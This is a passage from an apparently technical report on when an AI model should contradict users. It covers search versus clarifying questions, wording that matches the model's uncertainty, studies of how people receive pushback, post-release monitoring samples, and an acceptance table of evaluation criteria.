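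The assistant can also ask a question or look the matter up. A question suits facts that only the user knows, such as the diagnosis, and a search suits public facts, such as the year of a treaty. If a search always settled the matter, the assistant would contradict users only when it was right, and the average value would be *a*. This is 0.5 more than the value of giving reasons throughout the middle zone. If the delay reduces this value by 0.1, searching is worthwhile whenever *a* is between 0.1 and 0.95. If only half of all searches settle the matter and the rest reveal nothing, the range narrows to between 0.2 and 0.9.

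An assistant with a fast and reliable search tool should use it in most disputes about public facts. The middle zone is mainly for disputes that can't be settled by searching or by asking the user a question. Yona and colleagues point out that current search agents tend to search too much because they can't tell when they could answer correctly without searching. They want evaluations to penalize an agent for looking up facts it could already state correctly and for relying on sources that contradict those facts, even if the final answer is right.

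### Wording that matches the model's uncertainty

Yona and colleagues propose "faithful uncertainty", in which the firmness of a model's wording matches its internal uncertainty. The model should say "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am not sure" when it might well give a conflicting one. They argue that models can do this even if they can never fully separate their true answers from their false ones, because the wording has to match only the model's internal uncertainty.

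Hedging can let a model keep more of its correct answers. In the earlier simulation, a model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to meet a strict error target, but a model that hedges could offer them as possibilities for the user to check.

The obvious danger is that the assistant adds "I might be wrong" to every reply, which would be as uninformative to the user as a constant confidence of 0.6. Yona and colleagues raise this problem and therefore require the hedge to vary with each answer. Their proposal also does not prevent confident errors. Gemini 3, for example, would have counted as faithful when it firmly insisted on the wrong year.

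In a disagreement, an assistant that is 90% confident should still defer to users who are right 95% of the time. If its wording reflected only its own confidence, it would be too firm with these users. The assistant needs to convey both how sure it is of its own answer and how much weight it gives to the user's. For example, it might say that its sources consistently give one figure, but that the user's lab may have newer data.

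The reason for the assistant's doubt also matters, and a single confidence number can't convey it. A user told "It depends on what you meant" can clarify the question, while a user told "I don't recall" can look up the answer. Training a model to use such wording is awkward because a fixed set of examples may teach it to express doubt about facts it has since learned.

Yona and colleagues argue that a long answer can flag one uncertain date or line of code and state the rest plainly. They are replying to an objection a product team might raise, that users prefer decisive answers.

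### How people receive contradictions

A rule can correctly call for pushback and still fail because the user doesn't notice it. In October 2026, *Pushback in a Haystack* examined how seven models reply when a student or professor asks for search terms or papers about a false statement. Models pushed back in 65.3% of replies, but 29.4% of all replies mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, which usually came first. The replies averaged about 47 lines, and the pushback took up only two or three.

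Three hundred speakers of English, German or Chinese then rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading such replies. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation without any affirmation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, only 46.7% of English speakers' final ratings and 43.8% of German speakers' were "inaccurate", compared with about 29% in both languages after indirect pushback. Among Chinese speakers, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback changed the ratings significantly.

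These results support putting the contradiction first and in plain words, at least in English and German. But every statement in the experiment was false, so it can't show how many people a blunt but mistaken contradiction would mislead. If bluntness is equally persuasive whether the user is right or wrong, it makes correct contradictions more useful and mistaken ones more harmful without changing the threshold. The participants also had no stake in the statements, whereas a real user may have a view to defend.

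One fix the researchers tried was to begin the model's reply with "Wait a minute". This made models push back more often, but some of the increase came with more false alarms, so part of the effect was a greater readiness to object whether or not the user was wrong.

Evidence on how confident an AI should sound is mixed. In the four tasks that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed before their card experiment, the more confident the classifier was in "yes", the further people shifted toward that answer, whatever they had thought at first. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people an AI's verdicts on whether personal stories were true. Participants' ratings were closer to the AI's verdicts when it was more accurate, but further from them the more confident it was that someone had lied.

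Both findings can be true because Loconte and colleagues did not record what participants thought before they saw the AI's verdict. People's judgments may have moved toward a confident accusation and still remained far from it. When the AI judged a story truthful, the gap between its judgment and theirs did not grow with its confidence, so the resistance seems specific to accusations. It also hurt accuracy, since the more accurate AI had an AUROC of 0.90 on its own and people who saw its verdicts reached only 0.76. An assistant may therefore do better to dispute a user's claim without suggesting that the user was careless or dishonest.

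Simulated users cannot replace a trial with real ones. Huang found that one GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time whether the assistant had challenged its position or endorsed it. Its pushback depended instead on whether the assistant seemed to be right. It pushed back on 21% of the challenges that a judge considered correct and 49% of the others. In one conversation it argued against the view it was supposed to hold. Simulators based on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reacted to challenges more as people do, but they pushed back at least twice as often.

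### Monitoring after release

After release, experts should label a random sample of disagreements in every period, including those where the assistant gave way. Otherwise the designer will never see the corrections the assistant failed to make. With 1,000 contradictions a week, a 5% sample contains 50. If 45 of those are correct, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is about 79% to 96%, so a fall from 90% to 80% could easily go unnoticed for a week or two. High-stakes topics need larger samples.

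The share of disagreements in which the assistant contradicts the user can give early warning of problems, since measuring it needs no labels. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) used half of its data to choose thresholds that would make a model abstain at a given rate, and the actual rate on the other half was within 1.2 percentage points of the target on average. A jump of ten points after release therefore suggests that the users, the topics or the signal have changed. A steady rate doesn't rule out a problem, because the assistant can contradict users just as often but be wrong more often.

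*Confidence Is Not a Promise* found in its experiments that when conditions changed and the model got worse, rechecking the threshold every period kept accuracy at the promised level most often. The whole procedure needs to be repeated before a new model version is released, because its confidence scores may be distributed differently even if it is more accurate.

### Acceptance table

| Property | Measurement | Sign of failure | Remedy |
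|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration near the threshold | Accuracy just above and just below it, on disagreements | Accuracy on the wrong side of the threshold | Recalibrate |
| Discrimination | AUROC on disagreements, within each topic | Close to 0.5 | Find a better signal, search or ask |
| Net gain | Gain on the test half | No better than always or never contradicting | Use the better blanket policy |
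| Fairness to groups | Net gain and Wilson interval for each group | A loss in one group, or an interval too wide to tell | Recalibrate within the group, label more cases or only give reasons |
| Response to pushback | Shares of right and wrong users contradicted | Both shares rise or fall together | Judge the evidence apart from the pressure |
| Effect on users | Shares of right and wrong users who change their answer | Right users yield as often as wrong ones | Show evidence and reword |
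| Stability | Labelled random sample in each period | Accuracy below the range found in testing | Reset the threshold, and only give reasons until then |
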